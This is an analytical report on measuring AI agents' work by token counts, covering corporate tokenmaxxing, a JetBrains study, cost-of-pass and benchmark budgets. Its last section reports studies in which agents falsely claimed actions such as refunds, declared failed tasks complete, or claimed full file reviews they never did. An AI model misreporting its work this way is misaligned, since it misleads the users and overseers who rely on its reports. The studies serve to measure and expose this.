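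The marking of reasoning as restatement or padding seems sound. In one test the researchers deleted such text from Kimi K3's reasoning while it worked. On SWE-bench Verified this removed 41% of the reasoning, and the success rate was 89.5%, against 89.0% with the reasoning intact. On a tool-use benchmark it removed 46%, and success fell from 65.0% to 62.3%. Deleting all the reasoning cut success to 73.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 56.0% on the tool-use benchmark.

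Roughly 18% of output tokens were waste. On more than 45% of tasks, one agent's waste exceeded the entire output of another agent that solved the same task. Subtracting the waste would therefore bring some agents' token counts much closer together, but it would not correct the larger differences. An average reduction of 18% is small compared with a twofold spread between runs, or with the fourfold difference in Kimi K3's reasoning that Zeng and colleagues found between harnesses on the same tasks at the same effort.

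The method also counts some fruitless text as useful. When the researchers cut off the agents' internet access, the agents kept retrying installations that could no longer work. They wrote substantially more, yet the measured share of waste fell because each retry looked reasonable on its own. Something similar happened at higher effort settings. Kimi K3 wrote 6.6 times as many reasoning tokens per run at its top setting as at its low setting, and the judge model still classed 66% of them as useful. Moving from the second-highest setting to the top one added 0.80 million tokens with no measurable gain in success, and 81% of the additional tokens went to tasks whose outcome did not change.

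## Token spending as a measure of employees' output

Some employers rank or reward their staff by how many tokens they use, a practice that Silicon Valley calls tokenmaxxing. Like anyone who converts token counts into equivalent numbers of workers, these employers assume that more tokens mean more work. A company can test this assumption more directly than an outside analyst, because it knows how many tokens each employee used and at least some of what the employee produced.

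### Leaderboards, spending targets and salaries

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after the model Claude, to track token use among the company's more than 85,000 staff. It listed the top 250 users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). Staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user averaged 281 billion. The leaderboard went offline two days after the news site The Information reported on it, and Meta said its creator had chosen to remove it.

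Nobody outside Meta knows what those tokens cost. Munis priced the top user's tokens at $5 per million, or $1.4 million in total. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely valued the company's total at $900 million, or about $15 per million tokens, but expected Meta to pay much less. At the $0.99 per million that SemiAnalysis paid for heavily cached agent work, the top user's bill would be about $280,000 and the company's about $60 million.

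Other companies set spending targets. An engineer at Salesforce told Gergely about a desktop tool that showed staff their own spending next to an expected monthly minimum, which was then $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. They could look up any colleague's spending too. Engineers could exceed the monthly maximum by pressing a button. Salesforce also proposed its own unit of AI work because it considered tokens a poor one.

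In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. He did not explain why half of salary was the right amount. Nvidia sells the chips that generate the tokens. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that the company's best engineer spends the equivalent of a salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive". Munis reports no measurement behind that claim.

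### The argument for counting tokens

Defenders of the practice often argue that heavy use shows adoption and skill, which is a weaker claim than saying it shows output. Writing for DORA, a research programme on software teams, Conaway (2026) sets out this case in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* but rejects the practice on balance. About 30% of developers trust AI output little or not at all, and a leaderboard gives them a low-stakes reason to try the tools. Without some adoption there can be no benefit. The heaviest users may also have found better ways of working that they could teach to others. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* describes a similar hope that incentives will make staff skilled and comfortable with AI sooner.

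The best evidence for this view comes from Shopify, an online shopping company that introduced a token leaderboard in 2025. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, used the leaderboard to find the biggest spenders, then checked what they were doing with their tokens and judged the work itself. The company later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and added an automatic cut-off for sudden jumps in spending, which caught agents that were running out of control. Thawar told Gergely that it was more informative to ask who had the highest cost per token than who spent the most in total, because the people with the highest cost per token turned out to be doing in-depth work.

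OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) compares companies by output tokens per active user, which it treats as "a proxy for depth of use". By June 2026, the top tenth of OpenAI's business customers generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical customers, up from 2.6 times in January. Their employees were also more likely to use plugins, which connect agents to company data and tools (21% of weekly users, against 9%). This is reasonable evidence that token use goes with more advanced use of the product, but it is not evidence of what the customers gained. OpenAI also has a financial interest in this measure because it sells the tokens.

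Even adoption is hard to measure with token counts. The software engineer Steve Yegge publicly called Google's use of AI shallow. Google replied that 40,000 of its staff used agents every week, and Yegge answered with a threshold of four million tokens a day. Both could be right, because a few people account for most of the tokens and many others use the tools lightly.

### Five weeks of tokens and code at JetBrains

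In late 2026, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) became the first study to follow the token spending and output of the same people over time. The researchers, from JetBrains, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Irvine, studied 404 engineers at JetBrains, a company of about 2,600 people that makes tools for programmers. They matched the company's logs of every call to a coding agent to the engineers' commits over five weeks in summer 2026. A commit is a change to a program's code that an engineer records in the project's history. The median active week for an engineer had eight commits.

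They compared each engineer's weeks with one another, so that lasting differences between people would not distort the result. In simplified form, their model was

expected tokens = exp(c + w + d × log(commits))

Here c is the engineer's usual level of spending, and w covers anything that affected everyone in a given week, such as the release of a new model. If spending rose in proportion to output, d would be 1, and a week with twice the commits would use twice the tokens. The estimate of d was 0.26 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32), so a week with twice the commits used only about 20% more tokens. Conversely, a week with twice an engineer's usual spending had about 10% more commits (interval roughly 2% to 25%).

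Commits are a crude measure of output, since one may change a single line and another a thousand, which can hide a stronger relationship with spending. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used the number of lines changed to correct for this noise. The correction raised d to 0.48, still less than half of what proportional spending would require. Late output does not explain the gap either, because spending and commits were most closely related on the same day, and the relationship had disappeared after about four working days.

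Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, an engineer-week at the 90th percentile of spending used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as one at the 10th. Anyone who applied one conversion factor to these engineers would credit some of them with up to 240 times as much AI work as others who committed about as much code. Summing spending and commits by team made little difference (d was 0.31), although conversions rely on such errors cancelling out in large totals.

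The available measures of output, which were commits, lines changed, commits linked to bugs and the number of days with a commit, together explained 38% of the differences in spending between engineers and 13% of the week-to-week changes in one engineer's spending. An engineer's role and team predicted spending worse than guessing the weekly average. Which engineer it was accounted for 79% of the variation in the sample, so token spending at JetBrains was mostly a personal habit.

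#### Spending that did not vary with commits

In weeks when engineers used agents but made no commits, their token spending still averaged 77% of its usual weekly level. Agarwal and colleagues used the relationship between spending and commits to estimate what each engineer would have spent in a week without commits. Added up over all weeks, these estimates came to about two fifths of all tokens.

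That estimate is an upper limit because it includes the basic cost of using an agent and spending in weeks when the engineer wrote the commits by hand. It also depends on the assumed shape of the relationship. The two curves that fitted best gave 39% and 42%, while a curve that fitted badly gave 89%. The lower limit, which counts only weeks with above-median spending and no commits, is 3% of tokens.

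Token spending that produces no commits is not necessarily waste. The company also ran an anonymous survey of 412 employees, which the researchers could not link to individual logs. In 89% of technical staff's answers about the two main coding agents, respondents had used the agent that week for work other than writing code, such as analysing data, researching a topic or planning. They reported saving a median of 10 hours that week. But of the 67 answers that described how time was lost, about half mentioned wrong or low-quality output. The logs do not distinguish tokens spent on a prototype that settles a design question from tokens spent on a false lead.

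People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. AI use also takes up other people's time. Of 299 respondents, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, spending an average of 1.6 hours a week on it, which token counts don't include.

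#### How far the results reach

The study's main weakness is that commits leave out research, planning, design and code review. If engineers use agents most heavily for those activities, token use is more closely linked to useful work than to commits. Survey respondents who used an agent for several things besides coding reported saving more hours than those who used it only for coding, which gives some support to this possibility.

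Engineers also decided how much to use the agents, so the results are associations. If a busy week led to both more commits and more agent use, the 10% figure would overstate the effect of extra tokens. A manager could not assume that ordering everyone to double their spending would produce even a 10% gain. The study period was short. JetBrains also builds AI coding tools, so some of the spending may have gone to testing its own products.

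These limits make the study a weak guide to how valuable agents are, but they do much less to justify using token spending as a measure of output. A company that ranks its staff by tokens also does not know what the tokens were used for. JetBrains had no spending target, so the figures also show how loosely token spending tracks output even when employees have no target to inflate it for.

### Vendor data on tokens and merged code

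Companies that sell software analytics have much larger samples and usually measure output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a shared program, which is merged when the team accepts it. Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) covers 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. Developers in the bottom fifth of spending used about $3 worth of tokens in the quarter and merged 11 pull requests on average. Those in the top fifth used $1,822 worth and merged 23.

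Jellyfish summarises a related comparison as nearly ten times the tokens for about twice the throughput. But the tenfold gap is in tokens per pull request (7 million for the median developer, 69 million for the top tenth), so the gap in total tokens is larger.

Agarwal and colleagues restated this and other findings as the extra output that goes with ten times the spending, assuming that the relationship has the same strength at every level of spending:

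| Comparison | Extra output with ten times the spending |
|---|---|
| JetBrains, one engineer's weeks | about 35% |
| JetBrains, different engineers | about 30% |
| Jellyfish, developers grouped by usage | about 40% |
| One company that ordered staff to double merged pull requests | at most 76% |
| Press summary of vendor data | about 100% |

The vendor figures have not been peer reviewed, and they compare people who may differ in seniority, job or type of project. JetBrains avoids the second problem by comparing different weeks of the same engineer's work. Its similar result makes the overall pattern more believable.

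Vendors also divide token costs by merged pull requests, and Jellyfish reports a rise from $0.28 per pull request in the lowest usage tier to $89.32 in the highest. This comparison is misleading, because developers in the lowest tier, who spend $3 a quarter on tokens, write most of their code by hand, and the $0.28 leaves out the cost of their time. The ratio also falls in busy weeks. A JetBrains engineer who makes twice as many commits with 1.2 times the tokens uses 40% fewer tokens per commit, with no sign of having become better at using agents. Weeks spent entirely on a newly released model used about 45% more tokens than weeks without it for the same number of commits, so a product launch can raise the ratio.

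Amazon's view is more favourable. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls token use and similar measures "deeply flawed" but writes that they have correlated well with the outputs that matter. The memo gives no figures. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that managers should compare the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI users on their teams and check whether the heaviest users' output rises accordingly.

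At JetBrains, the engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as the one at the 10th, and engineers who used twice as many tokens had about 8% more commits. If that held across the whole range, the engineer at the 90th percentile would have about 60% more commits than the one at the 10th. Token counts can therefore correlate with output and still be nearly useless for estimating how much more one person produced than another.

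### Lines of code, an older count

Some companies made a similar mistake for decades when they measured programmers by lines of code, which were easy to count. Critics objected that this penalised programmers whose languages needed fewer lines for the same job, and rewarded padding. A programmer who replaces 300 tangled lines with 100 clear ones improves the program but lowers its line count.

Several critics, including Faros AI in *Tokenmaxxing* (2026), say that counting tokens repeats the mistake of counting lines of code, and Agarwal and colleagues found support for the comparison. Tokens are the worse measure because they are something the programmer used, not something the programmer produced. Programs with more lines tend to take more effort, closely enough that engineers used program size to forecast costs, whereas the token count rises whether or not the agent delivers anything. On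 benchmarks, failed attempts tend to use more tokens than successful ones.

Going back to counting lines of code would not help much. Line counts have become less informative now that agents write the code, and one practitioner cited by Agarwal and colleagues says that they correlate highly with token spending.

### When the count becomes a target

When token use isn't rewarded, people mostly use tokens because they have work to do, so the count carries a little information about that work. A reward gives them a second reason to use tokens, and the easiest way to earn it is to use them without doing any work. Conaway connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

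Token counts are unusually easy to inflate. Suppose an engineer leaves an agent with a history of 100,000 tokens running for another 100 steps. Re-sending that history at each step adds at least 10 million tokens to the count, more than the median developer in Jellyfish's data uses per merged pull request. If the provider charges $0.50 per million cached tokens, the re-sent history costs the employer about $5. Padding a program with 10 million tokens of extra code would take far more work, and a reviewer would notice.

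Some employees have reportedly used AI unnecessarily to raise their token spending. A new software engineer at Microsoft told Gergely's newsletter about asking an agent questions that the documentation already answered, and having it build prototypes only to throw them away, to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI. The newsletter also reported that engineers at Salesforce looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. Amazon staff reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank, which the company shut down in May 2026.

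These stories are plausible but anecdotal. The Microsoft and Salesforce accounts come from unnamed engineers, and Osmonbekov attributes the Amazon story to press reports. A Meta engineer's theory that the leaderboard was really meant to generate training data is speculation. Agarwal and colleagues also describe the reports of inflated use as anecdotal. The evidence that companies set such incentives is firmer. Huang and Bosworth made their remarks under their own names, Meta commented on its leaderboard, and Terkowitz warned Amazon's engineers that using these measures as targets could raise costs.

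Several employers have since backed away from rewarding token use. Meta told engineers in September that token counts would no longer be part of their evaluations, according to reporting that Gizmodo summarises. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* describes new limits on what Microsoft's engineers can spend. Cost was an obvious reason. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told the Associated Press that many large clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month (ABC News, *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades*, 2026). Spending $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers comes to $4 million a month.

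Nobody has measured how many tokens employees used only to raise their counts, and the totals that AI companies publish would include them. Epoch AI's estimate assumes 2.7 million tokens per worker per day. At that rate, the 60 trillion tokens on Meta's leaderboard equal about 740,000 digital workers, or almost nine for every employee. The number of digital workers would be the same if employees had used half of the tokens on prototypes that nobody wanted.

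## Tokens per completed task

Tokens per completed task is the total number of tokens spent, including those spent on failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks finished. For the crashing program that an agent fixed at the third attempt, the figure is 60,000 output tokens, although the successful attempt used only 10,000. If Meta had divided its 60 trillion tokens by the number of tasks its staff finished, every unwanted prototype would have raised the result, because it used tokens without completing a task.

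### From one attempt to one success

Suppose that each attempt at a task uses t tokens and succeeds with probability p, the success rate, and that a new attempt is always as likely to succeed as the last one was. N attempts then use N × t tokens and produce about N × p successes, so

tokens per completed task = (N × t) / (N × p) = t / p

A customer who retries a task until it succeeds needs an average of 1/p attempts, where p is the success rate. At a success rate of 25%, that is four attempts.

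A model that uses 150,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time needs about 167,000 tokens per completed task. A model that uses 50,000 and succeeds 25% of the time needs 200,000. The second model uses a third as many tokens per attempt but 20% more per completed task. It would have to succeed 30% of the time to match the first.

Failed attempts are often longer than successful ones, and the formula can allow for that. Let s be the average length of a success and f the average length of a failure. Each success comes with (1 − p)/p failures on average, so

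tokens per completed task = s + ((1 − p) / p) × f

Suppose 150,000 and 50,000 are the lengths of successful attempts, and failures run 1.6 times as long, the low end of the range in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. The first model then needs 150,000 + 240,000/9, or about 177,000 tokens per completed task. The second needs 50,000 + 3 × 80,000 = 290,000, which is 64% more than the first instead of 20% more. Dividing t by p gives the same totals if t is the average over all attempts. Measuring t only on successful runs would understate the second model's total as 200,000.

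The gap between failed and successful runs depends on the measure. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs took 2.77 times as many steps as successful ones and lasted 4.07 times as long, but cost only 1.27 times as much.

### Cost-of-pass and the human expert

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, put the same idea in money:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability of success

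Cost-of-pass comes from the economics of production, where a factory that sometimes makes defective goods has to recover their cost from the good ones. A model that never succeeds has an infinite cost-of-pass.

Measuring work in money accounts for differences in token prices, which a token total does not reflect. *Frontier Radar #3*, an analysis by the AI news site The Decoder, compares GPT-5.5 at $30 per million output tokens with DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.87. At those prices, a customer can run the cheaper model four or five times and still pay less, unless someone has to repair the result.

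Erol and colleagues also included a human alternative, estimating what an expert would charge for one correct answer on each benchmark. For an AIME problem they assumed 12 minutes at $45 to $100 an hour, or $9 to $20. For a GPQA Diamond question they assumed 35 minutes at $100 an hour, or $58. They assumed that the expert always succeeds and used the top of each price range. The times are rough. The AIME figure is the contest's three hours divided by its 15 problems, and the GPQA figure comes from skilled non-experts with web access, although the hourly rate is an expert's.

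On each problem, Erol and colleagues took the cost of the model or the expert, whichever was lower, and averaged over the benchmark, which keeps the result finite. OpenAI's o3-mini cost about two cents per attempt on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and succeeded 77% of the time, which comes to less than three cents per correct answer. With the expert included, the published figure is $2.03. That is almost exactly the average if the model never solved three of the problems and an expert did them for $20 each. With Indian wages, where the expert charges at most $4.55, the figure falls to $0.49. A cost-of-pass with a human fallback can therefore depend mainly on how many problems the model can't solve and on local pay.

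The model results, now out of date, cover ten models from 2024 and early 2025. They show that the cost of a correct answer halved every 2.6 months on one set of competition problems and every 7.1 months on AIME.

Erol and colleagues also showed that the measure can be cheated by telling a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer multiple-choice questions at random. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its cost-of-pass is four times the price of a one-letter reply. On GPQA Diamond that came to about $0.0002 per correct answer, against $8.07 for the best real model with its expert fallback. The guesses are useless because nothing shows which one in four is right. Dividing by p assumes that somebody can recognise a correct answer, and checking answers adds its own cost. One of their remedies is to count a pass only if the model succeeds several times in a row, which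 lowers a guesser's pass rate much more than a real model's.

### Ten agents on the same questions

*TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 70 questions about US Treasury records from 1793 to 2024. For each question, the agent had to find the right file among 1,435 scanned documents in a simulated Dropbox folder, read the page with a text-recognition service and reply with one number. A program checked whether the number was close enough to the correct value. Each agent tried each question three times at high reasoning effort in October 2026.

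The paper lists averages per attempt. Dividing them by the success rates gives the figures per success:

| Model | Success rate | Output tokens per attempt | Output tokens per success | All tokens per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 16,100 | 25,000 | 3.8 million | $2.41 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60% | 34,400 | 57,000 | 7.1 million | $4.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51% | 6,000 | 12,000 | 5.5 million | $1.20 |
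| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% | 46,600 | 91,000 | 26 million | $3.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 42% | 17,100 | 41,000 | 7.2 million | $2.85 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37% | 100,800 | 271,000 | 37 million | $0.68 |
| Kimi K3 | 28% | 16,400 | 59,000 | 19 million | $9.23 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 27% | 26,100 | 96,000 | 24 million | $0.87 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18% | 23,900 | 132,000 | 22 million | $19.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 8,000 | 48,000 | 20 million | $7.04 |

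GPT-5.6 Terra writes half as many tokens per attempt as Claude Opus 5.5 but twice as many per correct answer, which shows why token counts need to be adjusted for success rate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses the most tokens per success but costs the least, because it reads nearly everything from a very cheap cache. Ranking these agents by tokens would therefore lead to a different recommendation than ranking them by cost.

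The correction keeps failed attempts from counting as work, but it doesn't make the conversion factor k any steadier. Output tokens per attempt vary 17-fold across agents, and output tokens per success vary 23-fold. For all tokens, the range grows from under sixfold per attempt to almost tenfold per success. A person would need the same time for a given question whichever agent attempted it, so a k measured on Claude Opus 5.5 would be about ten times too small for DeepSeek. This comparison is a little rough, since the agents did not all solve the same questions.

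Many published per-task figures are averages over all tasks, including those the model failed. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs each model through a collection of benchmarks called the Intelligence Index, then divides the total cost, time and output tokens by the number of tasks. A model that gives up early on tasks it can't solve therefore lowers its averages. Dividing these averages by the model's score doesn't give the average per completed task, because the score combines success rates with ratings from head-to-head comparisons.

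These figures do track how spending changes between models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 at $3.76 per index task at its highest effort setting, compared with $3.14 for Claude Fable 5 and $2.34 for Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 produced about 1.7 times the output of Fable 5, and would have cost about $5.16 per task if Anthropic had not cut the price of cached tokens from $1 to $0.25 per million. In November, Artificial Analysis put the cost per task of Gemini 4 Neon about 17% below that of Gemini 4 Carbon.

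*FilingLoop* (2026), a benchmark in which agents review and correct corporate disclosures, avoids confusion by defining two figures. The first is system cost per scheduled task, averaged over all 380 tasks whether finished or not. The second is system cost per requirement that the agents fulfilled.

### When a retry repeats the failure

The t/p formula treats attempts like throws of a die. Now imagine a model that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half. Its success rate is 50%, so the formula gives 2t per completed task. But no task costs 2t. The solvable ones cost t, and no number of tokens will finish the rest. If the customer allows up to n attempts per task, the solvable half uses t per task and the other half n × t, so

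tokens per completed task = (t/2 + n × t/2) / (1/2) = (1 + n) × t

Tokens per completed task come to 2t if the customer allows one attempt at each task, 4t with three and 11t with ten, even though the model and the tasks are the same.

The same problem occurs in milder cases. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% on the other half, the pooled formula still gives 2t. A customer who retries until every task is done uses 1.1t per task on the first kind and 10t on the second, or about 5.6t on average.

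Real agents fall between the die and the all-or-nothing model. If Claude Opus 5.5 had the same 65% chance on every Treasury question, it would solve 96% of them at least once in three attempts and 27% all three times. The actual shares were 81% and 46%. Across all ten agents, Tambi and colleagues found fewer than half as many mixed results as chance would predict.

Retrying can repeat an error. In the paper's example question, a faint 8 in the scan looks like a 6. The digit is just as faint on every attempt, and 16 of the 30 attempts gave the same wrong number. In 72 of the 700 pairings of an agent with a question, the agent gave the same wrong number three times. Changing the agent helps only partly, since 62% of the wrong numbers were also given by another agent. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon succeed on different questions, and between them they solved 62 questions at least once, five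 more than Claude Opus 5.5 alone.

Two agents with the same average success rate can need very different amounts of computation to finish a backlog of tasks. Telling them apart requires running each task several times and measuring its success rate, not only the overall rate.

### Dropping the unsolved tasks

One way to avoid infinite costs is to count only the tasks a model solved. The published rates on the Treasury questions imply that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 32 questions in all three attempts, 15 in two, 10 in one and 13 in none, and that GPT-5.6 Terra solved 6 in all three, 2 in two, 13 in one and 49 in none. The table compares three ways of stating the cost per solved question. It assumes that a customer gives an agent up to three tries per question and stops at the first correct answer, and that each try costs that agent's average.

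| Model | Cost per attempt ÷ success rate | Up to three tries, all questions | Up to three tries, unsolved questions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.41 | $3.04 | $1.97 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $1.20 | $1.81 | $0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.68 | $0.94 | $0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | $19.60 | $27.45 | $5.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7.04 | $10.16 | $1.94 |

GPT-5.6 Terra costs more than three times as much per solved question as Claude Opus 5.5 when all questions are counted, but it appears slightly cheaper when unsolved questions are excluded. Weaker agents spend a larger share of their money on tasks they never finish, and excluding those tasks hides that spending.

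There are two reasonable alternatives. One is to compare models only on tasks that all of them solve, as Bai and colleagues did with 230 software issues. This compares like with like, but it leaves out the hard tasks, where the models differ most. The other is to assign every unsolved task the cost of having a human expert do it, as in cost-of-pass. This requires assumptions about wages and the expert's success rate.

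### The token budget

A token budget affects both halves of the fraction, since cutting a run off early saves tokens but loses successes that would have come later. Let F(B) be the share of attempts that succeed within a budget of B tokens, and A(B) the average number of tokens an attempt uses under that budget. Then

tokens per completed task = A(B) / F(B)

Suppose half of an agent's attempts succeed after 1 million tokens, a fifth succeed after 5 million, and the rest run until they exhaust the budget.

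| Budget | Average use per attempt | Success rate | Tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 50% | 2 million |
| 5 million | 3 million | 70% | 4.3 million |
| 10 million | 4.5 million | 70% | 6.4 million |

The same agent can average 2, 4.3 or 6.4 million tokens per completed task, depending on its token budget. The smallest budget isn't necessarily the best choice, because longer runs may solve harder tasks that no number of short runs would. Raising the budget from 1 to 5 million tokens adds 2 million tokens per attempt and raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, so each additional success takes 10 million tokens. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the task.

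Limits can also unintentionally distort a comparison. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) used Kimi K3 on software issues to test how the detail of a task description affects what an agent spends. The experiment first stopped runs after 60 steps, which mostly cut off those with sparse descriptions because they take more steps. When the researchers repeated the 112 affected runs with a limit of 120 steps, 108 completed successfully.

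#### The UK AI Security Institute's experiment

The largest study of how success depends on the token budget is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, counting input, output and reasoning.

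The setup was meant to let models use those tokens. When the history grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced older parts with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half of the runs it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it learned only that its answer had been saved. To prevent loops, a separate model ended any run that kept submitting the same answer. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition.

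The table shows the average gain in score when the token budget is raised from the highest level that published evaluations typically allow to the institute's own limit. A model counts as still improving if its score at that limit was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Tested limit | Gain, points | Still improving at the limit |
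|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | mostly the newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | a few |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | all six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | some, without a clear pattern |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | none |
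| 71 hacking challenges | not compared | 50 million | not compared | all ten |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | not compared | 100 million | not compared | three of five |

The two large gains are averages over models that differed widely, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The small TerminalBench gain is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it seems, because the budget there rose by only about a third.

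Scores often levelled off for reasons other than the token budget. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating its answer. On TerminalBench, a third of runs without feedback used up their tokens. More of the scores that levelled off might have kept rising with different software around the model or a different stopping rule, and McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound.

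Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. An evaluator who compares models over time using an old budget will miss part of that progress. Newer models also used fewer output tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks tested for this. The researchers counted only successful runs on tasks that a model solved at least twice, and they note that this can hide efficiency gains because newer models solve harder tasks. When they compared only tasks that every model had solved, the main pattern stayed the same.

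Another experiment compared one long run with ten short runs that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting 5 million tokens ten ways raised the share of questions solved at least once from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting 30 million tokens raised it only from 67% to 70%, and ten short runs beat one long run only at totals above about 23 million. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs. The best retry rule therefore depends on the task, and splitting helps only if someone can pick out the correct answer among the ten.

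### What a comparable figure has to state

Cost per task depends first on the task set. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 5 cost $2.34 per Intelligence Index task but $17.79 per task on AA-Briefcase, a set of multi-week business projects, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Results on the same index can also change over time. Artificial Analysis' product page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the model at $10.85 per task and a score of 50, compared with $3.76 and 66 in the September article. Artificial Analysis replaced most of the index's tests between June and November, which probably explains the difference.

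The rule for counting a success can affect the cost per completed task as much as the choice of model does. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, counts a task as solved only if the agent passes it in all three trials. Under that rule, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 71% of tasks at $2.67 per solved task. Its success rate on single attempts must have been at least 71%, so at $0.63 per run, each successful attempt cost at most $0.89, a third as much. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any of its submissions was right, and report that judging only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

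A reader also needs to know the limit on tokens, steps or time, how many attempts each task got, whether the agent was told when it was wrong, what happened to tasks it never solved, and the settings, including the harness and the reasoning effort. Claude Fable 5.1 used 11 times as many output tokens on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort as at low effort, and scored 66 instead of 58. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, going from low to maximum effort multiplied the cost of five software tasks by 3.6 to 6.5, although Kimi K3 solved four of the five at least 98% of the time. If a figure is in money, the reader also needs the date of the price list.

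Few published results include all this. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 descriptions of how developers and testers had run the seven benchmarks. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 93% no cost limit and 56% no number of attempts per task. Artificial Analysis gives more detail, publishing repeats and scoring rules for its index and step limits for its agent tests. TreasuryQA Bench gives nearly all the details, but its limit is 30 minutes rather than a number of tokens. Gemini 4 Argon ran out of time on 58 of its 210 attempts, so a faster connection to the same model might change its figure. The change would probably be small, because the agent had already worked out the answer in only seven of those 58 attempts.

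## Tokens per verified result

Tokens per verified result is the total number of tokens spent, including those for checking and for failed attempts, divided by the number of results that passed a stated check. The check has to be stated because "done" can mean that the agent reports the task as done, that the result passes an automatic test, or that a qualified person accepts it. In the bug-fixing example, the agent reported success on a patch that didn't work, and a colleague might still have rejected the one that passed the tests. The same runs can therefore give very different figures depending on the check, and a strict enough check may leave no results to divide by.

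### What agents report about their own work

An agent's own report is a poor check on its work, though it uses no extra tokens. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which models from eight families handled requests such as changing a flight or returning an order. After each conversation, a program compared the company's database with what it should have contained, and 1,730 conversations failed this check. In 45% of the failed airline conversations and 47% of the failed retail ones, the agent's last message reported an action that had not happened, such as a refund. In telecom the share was 3%, possibly because the simulated customer could check the result independently, but one such setting is thin evidence.

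A customer needs a different fraction, the share of jobs reported as done that are not. The airline agents succeeded 1,404 times and falsely reported success about 177 times, so about 11% of their success reports were wrong. The share is much higher on harder tasks. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four of six text-based agents declared the task complete in 99 to 100% of their runs on deliberately altered websites, and 54 to 85% of those runs had failed. On Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which covers office workflows across several apps, Claude Opus reported 72% of its failures as finished work, GPT-5.4 84% and Gemini 91%.

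An agent can also misreport how much of a job it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five file-review jobs, including a security audit and the vetting of a set of mathematical proofs. All the files fit into each model's context. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it, yet agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either described a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely reported a full review missed defects planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

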